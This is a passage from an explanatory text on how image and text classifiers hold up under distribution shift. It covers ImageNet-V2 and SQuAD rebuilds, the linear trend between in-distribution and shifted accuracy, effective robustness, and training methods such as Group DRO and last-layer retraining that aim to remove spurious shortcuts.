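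A made-up example shows the size of the effect. Suppose there are only two kinds of image, clear ones that 90% of people would select and doubtful ones that 60% would select. Clear images make up 80% of the old test set and 20% of the pool of new candidates. A classifier is right on 85% of clear images and 50% of doubtful ones.

Take the images that exactly eight of ten workers selected. A clear image gets this score 19.4% of the time and a doubtful one 12.1% of the time. In 1,000 old images, about 155 clear and 24 doubtful ones get it, so 86% of the old images with this score are clear. In 1,000 candidates, the numbers are 39 clear and 97 doubtful, so only 29% are clear. Replacing an old image with a candidate that has the same score will usually replace a clear image with a doubtful one. Repeating the calculation for every score from zero to ten gives these totals:

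| | Old test set | Candidate pool | New set with matched scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of clear images | 80% | 20% | 54% |
| Selection frequency, original ten workers | 84% | 66% | 84% |
| Selection frequency, fresh workers | 84% | 66% | 76% |
| Classifier's accuracy | 78% | 57% | 69% |

The classifier's accuracy drops nine points although the two test sets look perfectly matched. The researchers used the original scores to choose the images, so only scores from new workers can reveal the mismatch.

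Using more workers per image reduces the bias but never fully removes it. In a simplified model that Engstrom and colleagues solved exactly, the new set is a mixture of the distribution the researchers wanted and the unfiltered pool. The pool's share is (*α* + *β*) / (*n* + *α* + *β*), where *n* is the number of workers per image and *α* and *β* describe the spread of selection frequencies in the pool. If *α* and *β* are both 2, that share is 29% with ten workers and 9% with forty.

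Engstrom and colleagues then had forty new workers judge each image. Average selection frequency was 85.2% for the old images and 80.7% for ImageNet-V2, so the new images were harder to recognize. Both figures are well above those from 2019, probably because this experiment admitted only workers with a good record. But the original data also contain the bias. Repeating the matching with five of the original workers per image instead of ten increased the accuracy drop from 12 to 14 points, as expected from the bias.

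Correcting for the difference in selection frequency removes most of the drop. Engstrom and colleagues reweighted the ImageNet-V2 images to match the newly measured frequencies of the old ones, which reduced the average drop from 11.7 points to 5.7. Because those measurements are noisy, they also tried a standard statistical adjustment for the noise, which reduced the drop to 4.6 points, and an explicit model of the true selection frequencies, which reduced it to 3.6, plus or minus 1.5. The last figure depends on the form of the model, but varying the model's complexity gave similar results. The researchers also name sources of bias they didn't correct, such as workers who select more images than others regardless of which images are in the grid, so the true remaining drop may be even smaller.

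The correction also changed the slope from 1.13 to 1.01, with a margin of 0.09. A slope of about 1 is still no evidence of growing overfitting, but it no longer suggests that better models lose less accuracy. About eight of the original 11.7 points were lost because the new images were harder than their matched scores implied. The models still got those images wrong, but the correction undermines the claim that they fail on a nearly perfect copy of their test set.

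### People on the same images

Human accuracy on the harder images helps show whether their difficulty explains the models' drop in accuracy. In *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*, Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020) had five people classify 1,000 images from each set into the full 1,000 classes. They first trained on other ImageNet images, and could consult a guide to the classes and 100 example photographs of each one.

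About a fifth of ImageNet photographs have more than one correct label. A picture labeled "desk" may also show a screen and a mug, but the usual scoring counts "screen" as an error. When Shankar and colleagues accepted any correct label, the models' drops shrank to between 5 and 8 points. Part of the original drop therefore came from marking valid answers wrong. This correction may overlap with that of Engstrom and colleagues, so adding the two could overstate their combined effect.

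| | Old images | ImageNet-V2 |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 84.2% | 75.7% |
| Best model, trained on a billion Instagram images | 95.5% | 89.6% |
| Least accurate person | 91.9% | 91.1% |
| Most accurate person on the old images | 97.3% | 96.5% |

None of the five people lost more than 0.9 points, and one scored slightly higher on the new images. All five were authors of the study, and three had reviewed the test images months earlier, but the two who had never seen them lost only 0.9 and 0.7 points. With 1,000 images per set, each score has a margin of error of one or two points, so human accuracy may have dropped slightly, but not by as much as the models' did.

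This result seems to conflict with that of Engstrom and colleagues, whose hired workers found the new images harder. The likely reason is that those workers judged quickly and without training, while the five people had studied the classes and spent a median of 26 seconds on each image. A careful viewer can identify some images that are unclear at a glance. The human scores therefore show that a classifier can be equally accurate on both sets, although no model in the study was.

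Higher accuracy on the old images does not show whether models have caught up with people in this respect. *When does dough become a bagel?* (2022) found that two later models beat the best of the five people overall on the old sample, where that person scored 97.4% after the labels were revised. The person was still slightly better on classes of objects, and the paper made this comparison only on the old images.

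### The same experiment on text

The results might have been peculiar to images, so Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020) rebuilt SQuAD, a reading comprehension test, in *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*. Each SQuAD question comes with a Wikipedia passage, and the answer is a phrase in that passage. The F1 score measures, from 0 to 100, how much the words of a model's answer overlap with those of a human answer.

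The researchers took new passages from the same list of Wikipedia articles, using versions from about the time of the original test set, and hired workers to write questions under nearly the same instructions. They then ran more than 100 models that other teams had submitted to the SQuAD leaderboard. Scores on the old and new sets differed by only 1.5 points on average, even though teams had competed on the old set for almost four years. When new scores were plotted against old ones, they fell near a straight line with a slope of 0.92. That is slightly below 1, as expected with overfitting, but new scores did not level off among the best models.

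Miller and colleagues also avoided the problem that Engstrom and colleagues found, because they matched the passages by length. Length can be counted exactly, so chance measurement errors could not distort the selection. The small difference on Wikipedia suggests that a rebuilt test set need not produce a large drop.

The same procedure with passages from other sources gave larger drops:

| Source of the new passages | Average drop for models | Average drop for people | Slope |
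|---|---|---|---|
| *New York Times* articles | 3.8 | 0.1 | 1.02 |
| Reddit posts | 14.0 | 2.9 | 1.19 |
| Amazon product reviews | 17.4 | 3.0 | 1.36 |

Miller and colleagues attribute these drops to the text itself, because the question-writing procedure was the same for every source. The researchers again served as the human test-takers, after practicing on 500 questions. Their scores fell slightly on the Reddit and Amazon questions, which suggests that these questions are a little harder or more ambiguous, but not by enough to explain the models' losses. Models that scored higher on the old source still tended to score higher on the new ones, a pattern that also appears under many other kinds of shift.

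### Interpreting a drop

An accuracy drop in a single model is not enough to identify the cause. Recht and colleagues could argue against overfitting only because they had dozens of models of different ages, and human scores were needed to show that the harder images were still recognizable. Even with many models and human scores, a rebuilt test set can miss some faults because it is made the same way as the original. If workers tend to label a cluttered desk in a particular way, a model that has learned this tendency will score higher on both sets.

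Some evidence suggests that models do learn such habits. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) collected better labels for the old validation images. Accuracy on the old labels closely tracked accuracy on the new ones among the less accurate half of the models it tested, but the relationship was weaker among the more accurate half, so later gains on the old labels were a poorer guide to real improvement. ImageNet-V2 would probably not detect this, because its makers tried to reproduce the original labelling.

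As with the camera traps, the drop in accuracy does not show which shortcut, if any, the models used. Recht and colleagues suggested that the harder ImageNet images might show smaller objects, unusual poses or photographic filters, but did not test this. The rebuilt sets show that high test scores reflected real progress on similar images, and that careful people were more robust than any model tested on these sets by 2020.

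## The linear trend between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy

On the rebuilt versions of CIFAR-10, ImageNet and SQuAD, a model's score on the original test linearly predicted its score on the new one. If this trend holds under most shifts, anything that improves a model's accuracy on its ordinary test also improves its accuracy under shift, by an amount the line predicts. Taori and colleagues checked this on 204 existing ImageNet models. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) extended the check to satellite images, camera traps and other tasks. Together, the two studies make the strongest case that robustness follows accuracy, but they also found shifts where it doesn't.

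### Effective and relative robustness

Taori and colleagues' idea of comparing a model with ordinary models of the same accuracy becomes a formula once there is a line for the ordinary models. Let acc₁(*f*) be the in-distribution accuracy of a model *f*, and acc₂(*f*) its accuracy on the shifted test set. The baseline *β*(*x*) is the shifted accuracy that the line predicts for an ordinary model with an in-distribution accuracy of *x*. Effective robustness is the model's distance above or below that baseline:

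*ρ*(*f*) = acc₂(*f*) − *β*(acc₁(*f*))

An ordinary model should have an effective robustness near zero. A model with an effective robustness of two percentage points classifies two more out of every hundred shifted images correctly than its in-distribution accuracy predicts.

High effective robustness does not by itself make a model useful. Miller and colleagues describe a trick that replaces a model's answer with a random guess whenever a coin tossed for that image lands tails. The best network from the ImageNet-V2 experiment scored 82.9% on the old images and 72.2% on the new ones. With the coin toss, its accuracy falls to about 41.5% on the old images and 36% on the new ones. By the probit line worked out below, an ordinary model at 41.5% would score only about 31% on the new images, so the trick adds more than five points of effective robustness while halving the network's accuracy.

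Taori and colleagues therefore define a second quantity, relative robustness, which compares a model *f*′ that uses some robustness method with the same model *f* without it:

*τ*(*f*′) = acc₂(*f*′) − acc₂(*f*)

For the coin toss, this is minus 36 points. A method is useful only if both quantities are positive. If only relative robustness is positive, the method may only have raised in-distribution accuracy, which a better network design could also do. If only effective robustness is positive, the model would be more accurate on the shifted data without the method.

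Adversarial training had this second problem on video. In one test, a network had to classify a video frame and its near-identical neighbours, and a single wrong answer counted as a failure. On one collection of videos, adversarially trained versions of ResNet-50 averaged 4.3 points of effective robustness but −8.5 points of relative robustness. They lost less accuracy than similarly accurate models usually do, but the ordinary ResNet-50 still got more of the videos right.

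### The ImageNet testbed

The 204 models included 78 with ordinary training on ImageNet, 86 with a method meant to improve robustness and 30 trained on much more data. Taori and colleagues tested them under 213 conditions. Most of these were synthetic, chiefly 38 kinds of image corruption at several strengths, along with adversarial attacks and stylized images. Seven were natural shifts, including ImageNet-V2, ObjectNet (photographs of objects in varied scenes) and frames from two video collections.

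The line fitted most of the natural shifts closely. Its *r*², the share of the variation in shifted accuracy it explains, was 1.00 for ImageNet-V2, 0.95 for both ObjectNet and frames from the first video collection, and 0.83 for frames from the second, whose categories match ImageNet's poorly. Network design had little effect on shifted accuracy beyond its effect on ordinary accuracy.

On ImageNet-V2, the robustness methods barely moved models off the line, even when they helped a great deal against corruption:

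| Model and training | Accuracy on ImageNet | Average accuracy under corruption | Effective robustness on ImageNet-V2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary | 76.1% | 41.6% | −0.8 |
| ResNet-50, stylized and ordinary images, then ordinary alone | 76.7% | 44.0% | 0.0 |
| ResNet-50, two kinds of heavy augmentation (DeepAugment and AugMix) | 75.8% | 58.3% | −0.1 |
| EfficientNet-B8, adversarial images added | 85.4% | 71.9% | +0.5 |
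| ResNet-101, 300 million Google images | 79.2% | 53.5% | −0.2 |
| ResNeXt-101, a billion Instagram images | 85.1% | 64.8% | +1.5 |
| ResNet-152, 11,000 ImageNet classes | 76.2% | 47.3% | +2.1 |

Heavy augmentation added almost 17 points of accuracy on corrupted images but left the network on the ImageNet-V2 line. Even ordinary networks more accurate than ResNet-50 range from about 0.9 points below the line to 0.5 above it, so most of the differences in the last column are no larger than the usual scatter. The clear exceptions were trained on more data, but more data did not always help. The network trained on 300 million Google images, about 300 times the usual number, gained nothing. Another network, trained on the same images by a different method, gained 1.1 points, reducing its accuracy drop on ImageNet-V2 from an expected 8.6 points to 7.5.

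Taori and colleagues tested whether synthetic robustness predicts natural robustness by correlating the two across the models without ordinary training. For ImageNet-V2, the correlation was 0.24 with robustness to corruption and −0.05 with robustness to adversarial attacks. For ObjectNet, both were slightly negative. The correlations with corruption robustness were higher for the video frames, at 0.61 and 0.52. Robustness to some single corruptions, including brightness and blur, was a better predictor than the average over all corruptions, but training a network on brightened or blurred images did not make it more robust to the natural dataset shifts. Robustness to synthetic corruption is therefore weak evidence of robustness to new photographs, which matters for the stylized networks and the developmental visual diet because their gains were almost all on synthetic tests.

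The gains of one or two points were on ImageNet-V2, and other tests showed larger ones. A ResNet-50 trained on JPEG-compressed images had 5.4 points of effective robustness and 6.3 points of relative robustness on frames from the second video collection, although the benefit did not recur across the other natural shifts. The biggest exception is ImageNet-R, a set of paintings, cartoons, sculptures and other renditions of 200 ImageNet classes, which Taori and colleagues analysed separately. On ImageNet-R, extra training data gave up to 29.1 points of effective robustness, the combined augmentation gave 11.2, and one form of adversarial training gave 22.7, with a relative robustness of 5.7. A painting lacks the usual surface texture of its subject, and these methods may help because they disturb texture during training. The claim that robustness methods don't transfer to natural shift holds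 for new photographs of the same kinds of object, but it is too strong as a general statement.

ImageNet-A shows how much the choice of test images can shape the trend. It contains only photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassified. Networks less accurate than ResNet-50 score close to chance on it, but above that level each additional point of accuracy on ImageNet comes with at least eight points on ImageNet-A. The line bends at ResNet-50's accuracy because the images were selected using that network's errors.

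### How the scale decides what counts as robust

A model's effective robustness also depends on the scale used to fit the line. Recht and colleagues published their ImageNet line in plain percentages, with new accuracy equal to 1.11 times the old accuracy minus 20.2 points. They also found that a probit scale gave a better fit across all their ImageNet models, whose old accuracy ranged from 21% to 83%. The published scores show that the two lines can lead to opposite conclusions about the same model.

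Two models suffice for a rough probit line. The best network's scores of 82.9% and 72.2% become 0.950 and 0.589 on the probit scale, and AlexNet's 56.5% and 44.0% become 0.164 and −0.151. The slope is (0.589 + 0.151) / (0.950 − 0.164), or 0.94, and the line through both points is

Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) = 0.94 × Φ⁻¹(old accuracy) − 0.305

where Φ⁻¹ converts an accuracy to the probit scale. For a model that scored 35.1% on the old images, Φ⁻¹ is −0.383. The line turns this into −0.665, which corresponds to a new accuracy of 25.3%.

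| Model | Old images | New images | Raw line predicts | Effective robustness, raw | Probit line predicts | Effective robustness, probit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best network | 82.9% | 72.2% | 71.8% | +0.4 | 72.2% | 0 (by construction) |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 66.7% | +0.3 | 66.7% | +0.3 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 62.2% | −0.3 | 62.0% | −0.1 |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 42.5% | +1.5 | 44.0% | 0 (by construction) |
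| Fisher vectors | 35.1% | 24.1% | 18.8% | +5.3 | 25.3% | −1.2 |

The last model uses Fisher vectors, a technique from before deep networks became standard. Measured against the raw line, it has 5.3 points of effective robustness, more than twice as much as any network in the previous table, but measured against the probit line, it is slightly less robust than expected. The raw line cannot hold for weak models, because it predicts a negative out-of-distribution accuracy for any model with an in-distribution accuracy below 18.2%.

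The choice between raw and probit scales also affects how robust strong models appear. The line for raw CIFAR-10 accuracy predicts 93.6% on the new pictures for the best network, which scored 95.5%, so the network appears to have almost two points of effective robustness. This apparent robustness disappears on the probit scale, where a line through two weaker CIFAR-10 models, a VGG network and a model that is not a deep network (85.6% on the old pictures and 73.1% on the new), predicts 95.6%.

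The two lines agree to within half a point between 74% and 83% ImageNet accuracy, where most networks of that period lie, so the choice of scale matters mainly for models much better or worse than those that define the line. A line through two models is only an illustration, and a proper baseline uses every ordinary model available. Taori and colleagues fitted theirs on a logit scale, the logarithm of the ratio of accuracy to error, which behaves much like the probit scale. Through the same two ImageNet models, a logit line predicts 26.2% for the Fisher-vector model instead of 25.3%.

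### A ratio under the same name

Some researchers define effective robustness without using the trend line. *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?* (Ponnock, 2026) defines it as out-of-distribution accuracy divided by in-distribution accuracy. This ratio is easy to calculate and doesn't require a collection of ordinary models. But it doesn't compare a model with others of the same in-distribution accuracy, which was the purpose of the original measure. A more accurate model will usually have a higher ratio just because it is more accurate. On the ImageNet-V2 scores above, the ratio is 0.69 for the Fisher-vector model, 0.78 for AlexNet and 0.87 for the best network, although all three lie on or near one probit line.

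This changes one of Ponnock's results. Ponnock trained small image networks to copy a teacher network's attention maps, which record how much each part of an image draws on every other part. Across fifteen training runs, the ratio rose with training length, with a correlation of 0.978. The correlation becomes negative in an appendix that measures distance from a probit line instead, between −0.56 and −0.85 depending on which models define the line. Networks that trained longer were more accurate on shifted images, but they improved less than their gain in ordinary accuracy predicted.

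The recalculated line is based on at most 24 models from one study, all between about 82% and 89% accurate, so the change of sign is more trustworthy than the exact figures. Ponnock points out the difference in definition and bases the main conclusions on networks of equal or nearly equal accuracy, for which the ratio and the distance from the line give the same ranking. Comparing "effective robustness" across papers requires checking whether each paper reports the ratio or the distance.

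### The trend beyond ImageNet

ImageNet and the datasets derived from it could be a special case, since they share classes, image sources and researchers. Miller and colleagues trained more than 3,000 models on five datasets and plotted their accuracies on a probit scale. The models ranged from nearest-neighbour classifiers and random forests to the best convolutional networks.

| Training data | Shifted test data | Models | *R*² |
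|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2, another rebuilt test set | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10, the same classes with images from ImageNet | 949 | 0.991 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 pictures with artificial fog | 790 | 0.990 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-V2 | 219 | 0.996 |
| Computer-drawn objects, for estimating their pose | The same objects with other lighting and textures | 39 | 0.975 |
| Satellite images from 2002 to 2013 | Images from 2016 to 2018, scored on the worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
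| Camera traps, networks first trained on ImageNet | New camera locations | 66 | 0.881 |
| Camera traps, networks trained from scratch | New camera locations | 63 | 0.536 |

The satellite result is the most persuasive, because the shift comes from a real application and combines a change of period with a change of region. The camera-trap result for networks trained from scratch is much weaker than the others, though Miller and colleagues still count the dataset among those with a linear trend. A high *R*² also depends on how widely the models' accuracies vary. When they range from poor to excellent, a line can explain nearly all of the variation and still miss an individual model's accuracy by a percentage point or two, which is as large as the gains that Taori and colleagues found on ImageNet-V2.

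Changing how a model is built or trained usually moved it along the line. Miller and colleagues varied model size, the optimization algorithm and the strength of regularization, which discourages a model from fitting its training data too closely. They also tested networks after every pass through the training data, and trained others on random samples of 1% to 80% of CIFAR-10. In each case the models stayed on the original line, with an *R*² of 0.99. Taori and colleagues had found the same on ImageNet, where training on as little as a thirty-second of the images, or on an eighth of the classes, lowered accuracy but left effective robustness on ImageNet-V2 unchanged. More data of the same kind therefore seems to raise accuracy without improving effective robustness.

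For shifts such as CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-10.1, Miller and colleagues make a testable conjecture that the line predicts the shifted accuracy of every model with ordinary training to within one percentage point. If they are right, a developer who expects such a shift can choose among models by in-distribution accuracy alone. They do not conclude that everyone should work only on in-distribution accuracy, partly because some shifts have no such line and pretraining sometimes moves models off the line when there is one.

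### Why a straight line might appear

Older theory gives little reason to expect this linear trend. It usually bounds the difference between a model's in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy by some measure of the distance between the two distributions. If that bound is 15 points, a model that scores 90% in distribution could score anywhere from 75% to 100% on the shifted data, so two models with the same in-distribution accuracy could differ widely there. The measured accuracies instead lie in a narrow strip, well below the diagonal where the two accuracies are equal.

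Miller and colleagues offer a simple model in which a line does appear. There are two equally common classes, and each input is a list of *d* numbers. The inputs of one class are normally distributed around a centre *μ*, those of the other around −*μ*, with standard deviation *σ* in every direction. A linear classifier with weights *θ* multiplies each number by its weight, adds up the results and answers according to the sign. Its accuracy on the probit scale is then

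Φ⁻¹(acc₁) = *θ*·*μ* / (*σ*‖*θ*‖)

which is the distance from the class centre to the classifier's boundary, counted in standard deviations.

The shift moves the centre to *αμ* + *β*Δ, where Δ is a random direction of length 1, and changes the standard deviation to *γσ*. Putting these into the same formula gives

Φ⁻¹(acc₂) = (*α*/*γ*) × Φ⁻¹(acc₁) + (*β*/(*γσ*)) × (*θ*·Δ / ‖*θ*‖)

The last factor measures how far the random direction points along the classifier's weights. Unrelated directions in a high-dimensional space are almost always close to perpendicular, so this factor is typically about 1/√*d*, or 0.003 for 100,000 dimensions. That is small enough to ignore, which leaves a straight line with slope *α*/*γ*, the same for every classifier. With *α* at 0.7 and *γ* at 1, a classifier with 97.7% accuracy in distribution falls to 91.9% out of distribution, and one with 84.1% falls to 75.8%.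 In a simulation with these settings, nearest-neighbour and other nonlinear classifiers also followed the line, although the proof doesn't cover them.

The argument assumes that the shift is unrelated to what the classifiers learned. If Δ points along a feature that the models rely on, the last term is no longer small, and models that rely on the feature to different degrees will end up far apart in out-of-distribution accuracy. The reversed colour cue in the coloured digits is an example. The greyscale network was less accurate in distribution but more accurate at test, so a shift can even reverse the trend. On this theory, models can take shortcuts and still lie on the line, so long as the shift doesn't affect a shortcut that some models rely on more than others.

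The theory also predicts that the linear trend will break down if the shift changes the pattern of variation in the inputs, for example by adding equal noise in every direction to data that vary more in some directions than in others. CIFAR-10 pictures with ordinary Gaussian noise fit this prediction, with an *R*² of only 0.44. When Miller and colleagues gave the noise the same pattern of variation as the pictures, *R*² rose to 0.93. The theory does well for such a simple model, but it does not explain why the trend holds well under artificial fog.

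The formula also doesn't explain why the lines have an offset. Its line passes through zero, so a two-class classifier at 50% accuracy stays at 50%, while the ImageNet-V2 line above is shifted down by 0.305. The model of image difficulty proposed by Recht and colleagues allows for an offset. Its slope is √(*σ*₁² + 1) / √(*σ*₂² + 1), where *σ*₁ and *σ*₂ are the spreads of difficulty in the old and new images, and its offset depends on how much harder the new images are on average. A slope of 0.94 and a negative offset would mean that the ImageNet-V2 images are harder and slightly more varied in difficulty. Recht and colleagues present this model as an illustration, not as the true cause.

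### Where pretraining shifts the line

In the Gaussian model, a classifier can lie above the line if it has learned from other data that contain information about the shift. Pretraining a network on a large general dataset before training it on the task could provide such information. Miller and colleagues trained networks pretrained on ImageNet further on each task. On CIFAR-10 and the satellite images, these networks were more accurate both in and out of distribution, but they stayed on the same line as networks trained from scratch. On the camera trap images, they followed a different line, and its position was affected by the strength of weight decay, a form of regularization.

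Miller and colleagues suggest that pretraining on ImageNet may teach a network to cope with new camera angles, because ImageNet shows animals and objects from many viewpoints, while each camera trap has only one. This would be of little use for satellite images, which are always taken from directly above. Miller and colleagues did not test this explanation. If it is right, the benefit of extra data depends on whether the data vary in the same way as the shift, which could also explain why extra data gave uneven results on ImageNet-V2.

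They also tested ImageNet networks on CIFAR-10 without further training, by restricting the answers to the matching classes. Nothing in these networks' training favoured the original CIFAR-10 pictures over the rebuilt ones. Their accuracies fell on a separate line, closer to equal accuracy on both sets but still below it. Part of the usual drop therefore seems to come from training on CIFAR-10, where networks learn patterns that hold better in the original pictures, and part from the rebuilt pictures being harder for current networks. Two versions of CLIP, which learns from captioned web images and can classify without training on the task, were only slightly above the ordinary line.

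### Equal accuracy, different behaviour

The trend fails most clearly on Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images from several hospitals. Models must decide whether a small patch contains tumour, and the shifted test images come from a hospital absent from the training data, where staff stain and scan the tissue differently. Among models with an in-distribution accuracy of 95%, accuracy at the new hospital ranged from about 50%, which is chance, to about 95%.

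The spread on Camelyon17 remained when Miller and colleagues averaged each model over ten runs, so chance differences between training runs do not explain it. Pretraining on ImageNet did not reduce the spread either. Strong augmentation narrowed it considerably but did not remove it, which is some evidence that the models differ in how much they depend on superficial properties of the images, such as colour. The test data may also contribute to the spread. Patches from one slide resemble each other, so thousands of patches may carry only as much information as a much smaller number of independent images. When Miller and colleagues imitated this on CIFAR-10 by filling the test set with altered copies of a few pictures, out-of-distribution accuracy became more variable. Doing the same to the training set had a much smaller effect. The spread on Camelyon17 may therefore reflect both real differences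 between models and measurement noise.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) named the wider problem in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. A training procedure is underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data but behave differently elsewhere. Miller and colleagues cite the paper as evidence that the linear trend is not universal. In a small example from Ponnock's experiment, three networks that differed only in their random starting point all reached about 82% accuracy on ordinary images, but their accuracy on shifted images ranged from 43.7% to 48.0% of their ordinary accuracy. Because their ordinary accuracy was about equal, the differences in this ratio are not a by-product of how it is defined.

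The star and moon pictures were underspecified in the same sense, since several rules fitted them equally well. Under many shifts, models with equal in-distribution accuracy make similar mistakes at similar rates, so that accuracy is a good guide to which model to use. On Camelyon17 it is not a reliable guide. A developer cannot tell from in-distribution scores which situation applies, and can find out only by testing several models on data from another source.

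## Training methods meant to remove shortcuts

If models with the same in-distribution accuracy can behave differently under shift, training could be made to favour the ones that stay accurate. Several methods change the objective, or retrain part of the network on chosen data, so that relying on a spurious feature no longer helps the model in training. On test sets built around one known shortcut, these methods raise accuracy by roughly 10 to 40 points on the examples where the shortcut fails. Most of that advantage disappears in broader comparisons.

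### Birds on the wrong background

The usual test of these methods is Waterbirds, a dataset made by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues introduced it in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019). The task is to tell waterbirds, such as gulls and pelicans, from landbirds. In the training images, 95% of the waterbirds appear against an ocean or lake and 95% of the landbirds against a forest.

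| Group | Training images | Share of training images | Accuracy of a background-only rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 73.0% | 100% |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 3.8% | 0% |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 1.2% | 0% |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 22.0% | 100% |
| All | 4,795 | 100% | 95.0% |

A rule that uses only the background classifies 4,555 of the 4,795 images correctly but gets every image in two groups wrong. Suppose another rule uses only the bird and is right 90% of the time in each group. The background rule has the higher average accuracy, 95% to 90%, but its worst-group accuracy, which is its accuracy on the group where it does worst, is 0%, compared with 90% for the bird rule.

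Networks rely only partly on the background. After ordinary training, the ResNet-50 tested by Sagawa and colleagues had an average accuracy of 97.0% and an accuracy of 63.7% on its worst group.

### Invariant risk minimization

The method that Arjovsky and colleagues proposed does not need to know what the shortcut is. It needs training data in separate environments, such as different places or years, and assumes that a spurious feature predicts the label better in some environments than in others. The network has two parts, a representation Φ that turns an image into features and a classifier *w* that turns the features into an answer. With *Rᵉ* for the average loss in environment *e*, the objective is

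minimize Σₑ *Rᵉ*(*w*∘Φ), subject to *w* being the best possible classifier on top of Φ in every environment

For example, a dataset might contain equal numbers of bird photographs from two regions. The background indicates the right answer 92% of the time in one region and 98% in the other, while the bird's appearance does so 90% of the time in both. A classifier that uses the background should be 92% confident in the first region and 98% in the second, so no single background classifier is best in both. One that uses the bird's appearance should be 90% confident everywhere, so it meets the condition that the same classifier be best in both regions.

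Enforcing the condition exactly would mean solving a separate optimization problem in every environment for each candidate Φ. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore replace it with a penalty. Φ now produces the score itself, *w* is a single number that multiplies the score, and training minimizes

Σₑ [ *Rᵉ*(Φ) + *λ* × (the slope of *Rᵉ*(*w*·Φ) at *w* = 1)² ]

The slope is zero if scaling all the scores up or down would not lower the loss in that environment. It is nonzero if the network is overconfident or underconfident there. The setting *λ* controls the weight of the penalty.

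In the two-region example with the standard logarithmic loss, a background network fitted to the pooled photographs is 95% confident in both regions, and its losses add up to 0.397. This confidence is too high for the first region and too low for the second, so the squared slopes add up to 0.0156. The bird network has a higher loss, 0.650, but no penalty, so it beats this background network only if *λ* is above about 16. Below that value the method returns the shortcut, and researchers cannot use the training loss to find the right value.

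The method requires training data divided into environments. The coloured digits come as two training sets, but Waterbirds comes as one pool of images, which anyone using the method would first have to divide.

### Group DRO

Group distributionally robust optimization, or Group DRO, aims at the worst group directly. Let *L*₍g₎ be the average loss in group *g*, and *n*₍g₎ the number of its images out of *n* in total. The two objectives are

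ordinary training: minimize Σ₍g₎ (*n*₍g₎/*n*) × *L*₍g₎

Group DRO: minimize the largest *L*₍g₎

The algorithm keeps a weight for each group. It multiplies a group's weight by exp(*η* × loss), where *η* is a small step size, and rescales the weights to add up to 1. It then adjusts the network, with each image counting in proportion to its group's weight. Suppose the four Waterbirds groups start at 25% each, the losses are 0.1 in the two large groups and 2.0 in the two small ones, and *η* is 0.1. If the losses stay the same, ten updates raise the weight of each small group to 43.5% and lower that of each large group to 6.5%. The 56 waterbirds on land, which make up 1.2% of an ordinary average, then supply almost half of the training signal.

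This requires labeling both the bird and the background in every training image. Whether the method works also depends on how the groups are chosen. If the groups were the two regions of the earlier example, the background rule would misclassify at most 8% of images in its worst region and the bird rule 10%, so minimizing the worst group's error would still select the shortcut. The objective works on Waterbirds because the groups already separate images by background, the feature that misleads the network.

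Even with these labels, results were disappointing under standard settings. A large network can memorize its training images, so the training loss is close to zero in every group and Group DRO has almost no loss left to reduce in the worst one. On CelebA, where the task is to recognize blond hair and the spurious feature is gender, Group DRO and ordinary training both scored 41.1% on the worst group. On Waterbirds, Group DRO scored 76.9% and ordinary training 60.0%.

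Sagawa and colleagues then prevented memorization, either with a much stronger penalty on large parameters or by stopping after one pass through the data. With the stronger penalty, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose to 84.6% for Group DRO but fell to 21.3% for ordinary training. With early stopping, the figures were 86.0% and 6.7%. A network that cannot fit every training image will misclassify some, and average accuracy falls least if those are the 56 waterbirds on land.

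Small groups also lose more accuracy between training and testing. A further correction therefore adds *C*/√*n*₍g₎ to each group's loss, where *n*₍g₎ is the group's size. At *C* = 2, this adds 0.27 for the group of 56 and 0.03 for the group of 3,498. With the strong penalty, the correction raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5%. In the final comparison, Group DRO reached 91.4% accuracy on the worst group, against 63.7% for ordinary training, but its average accuracy was lower, at 93.5% against 97.0%.

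Giving every group equal weight did nearly as well on Waterbirds, at 88.0%. It did not help on MultiNLI, a collection of sentence pairs in which words like "never" are a spurious sign that the sentences contradict each other. Equal weighting scored 64.8% there, below both ordinary training (66.4%) and Group DRO (77.7%).

The group labels do not have to be exact. Sagawa and colleagues replaced the gender label in CelebA with one for wearing lipstick and added four irrelevant attributes, which made 64 groups. Worst-group accuracy on the original four groups was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% for exact labels and 37.8% for ordinary training. Choosing the substitute label still required knowing roughly what the spurious feature was.

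### Retraining only the last layer

In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) found that much of this effort may be unnecessary, because ordinary training already teaches the network to recognize the birds. Their ordinary ResNet-50 scored 73.8% on its worst group in normal Waterbirds images but 93.7% when they replaced the background with plain grey. They also trained a network on a version of the dataset in which every waterbird was on water and every landbird on land. It scored 38.4% on the worst group with backgrounds and 94% without them. A network trained only on birds against grey reached 95.5%.

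The Waterbirds networks started from ImageNet weights, so some of their ability to recognize birds may have come from that earlier training. But Kirichenko and colleagues found the same result in networks trained from scratch on joined images like those of Shah and colleagues, with an easy digit above a harder picture. When the digit agreed with the label 95% or 99% of the time, the network's internal features still held almost all the information about the harder picture. Much of that information was missing only when the digit always agreed with the label and the picture was much harder than the digit, as with a car or truck. The simplicity bias in those experiments therefore has more effect on which features the network uses than on which it learns.

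Their method, deep feature reweighting, follows from this in three steps:

1. Train the whole network in the ordinary way, with no group labels.
2. Take a small set of images with labelled groups and keep equally many from each group.
3. Discard the network's last layer, which weighs the features to produce an answer, and fit a new one to the balanced images.

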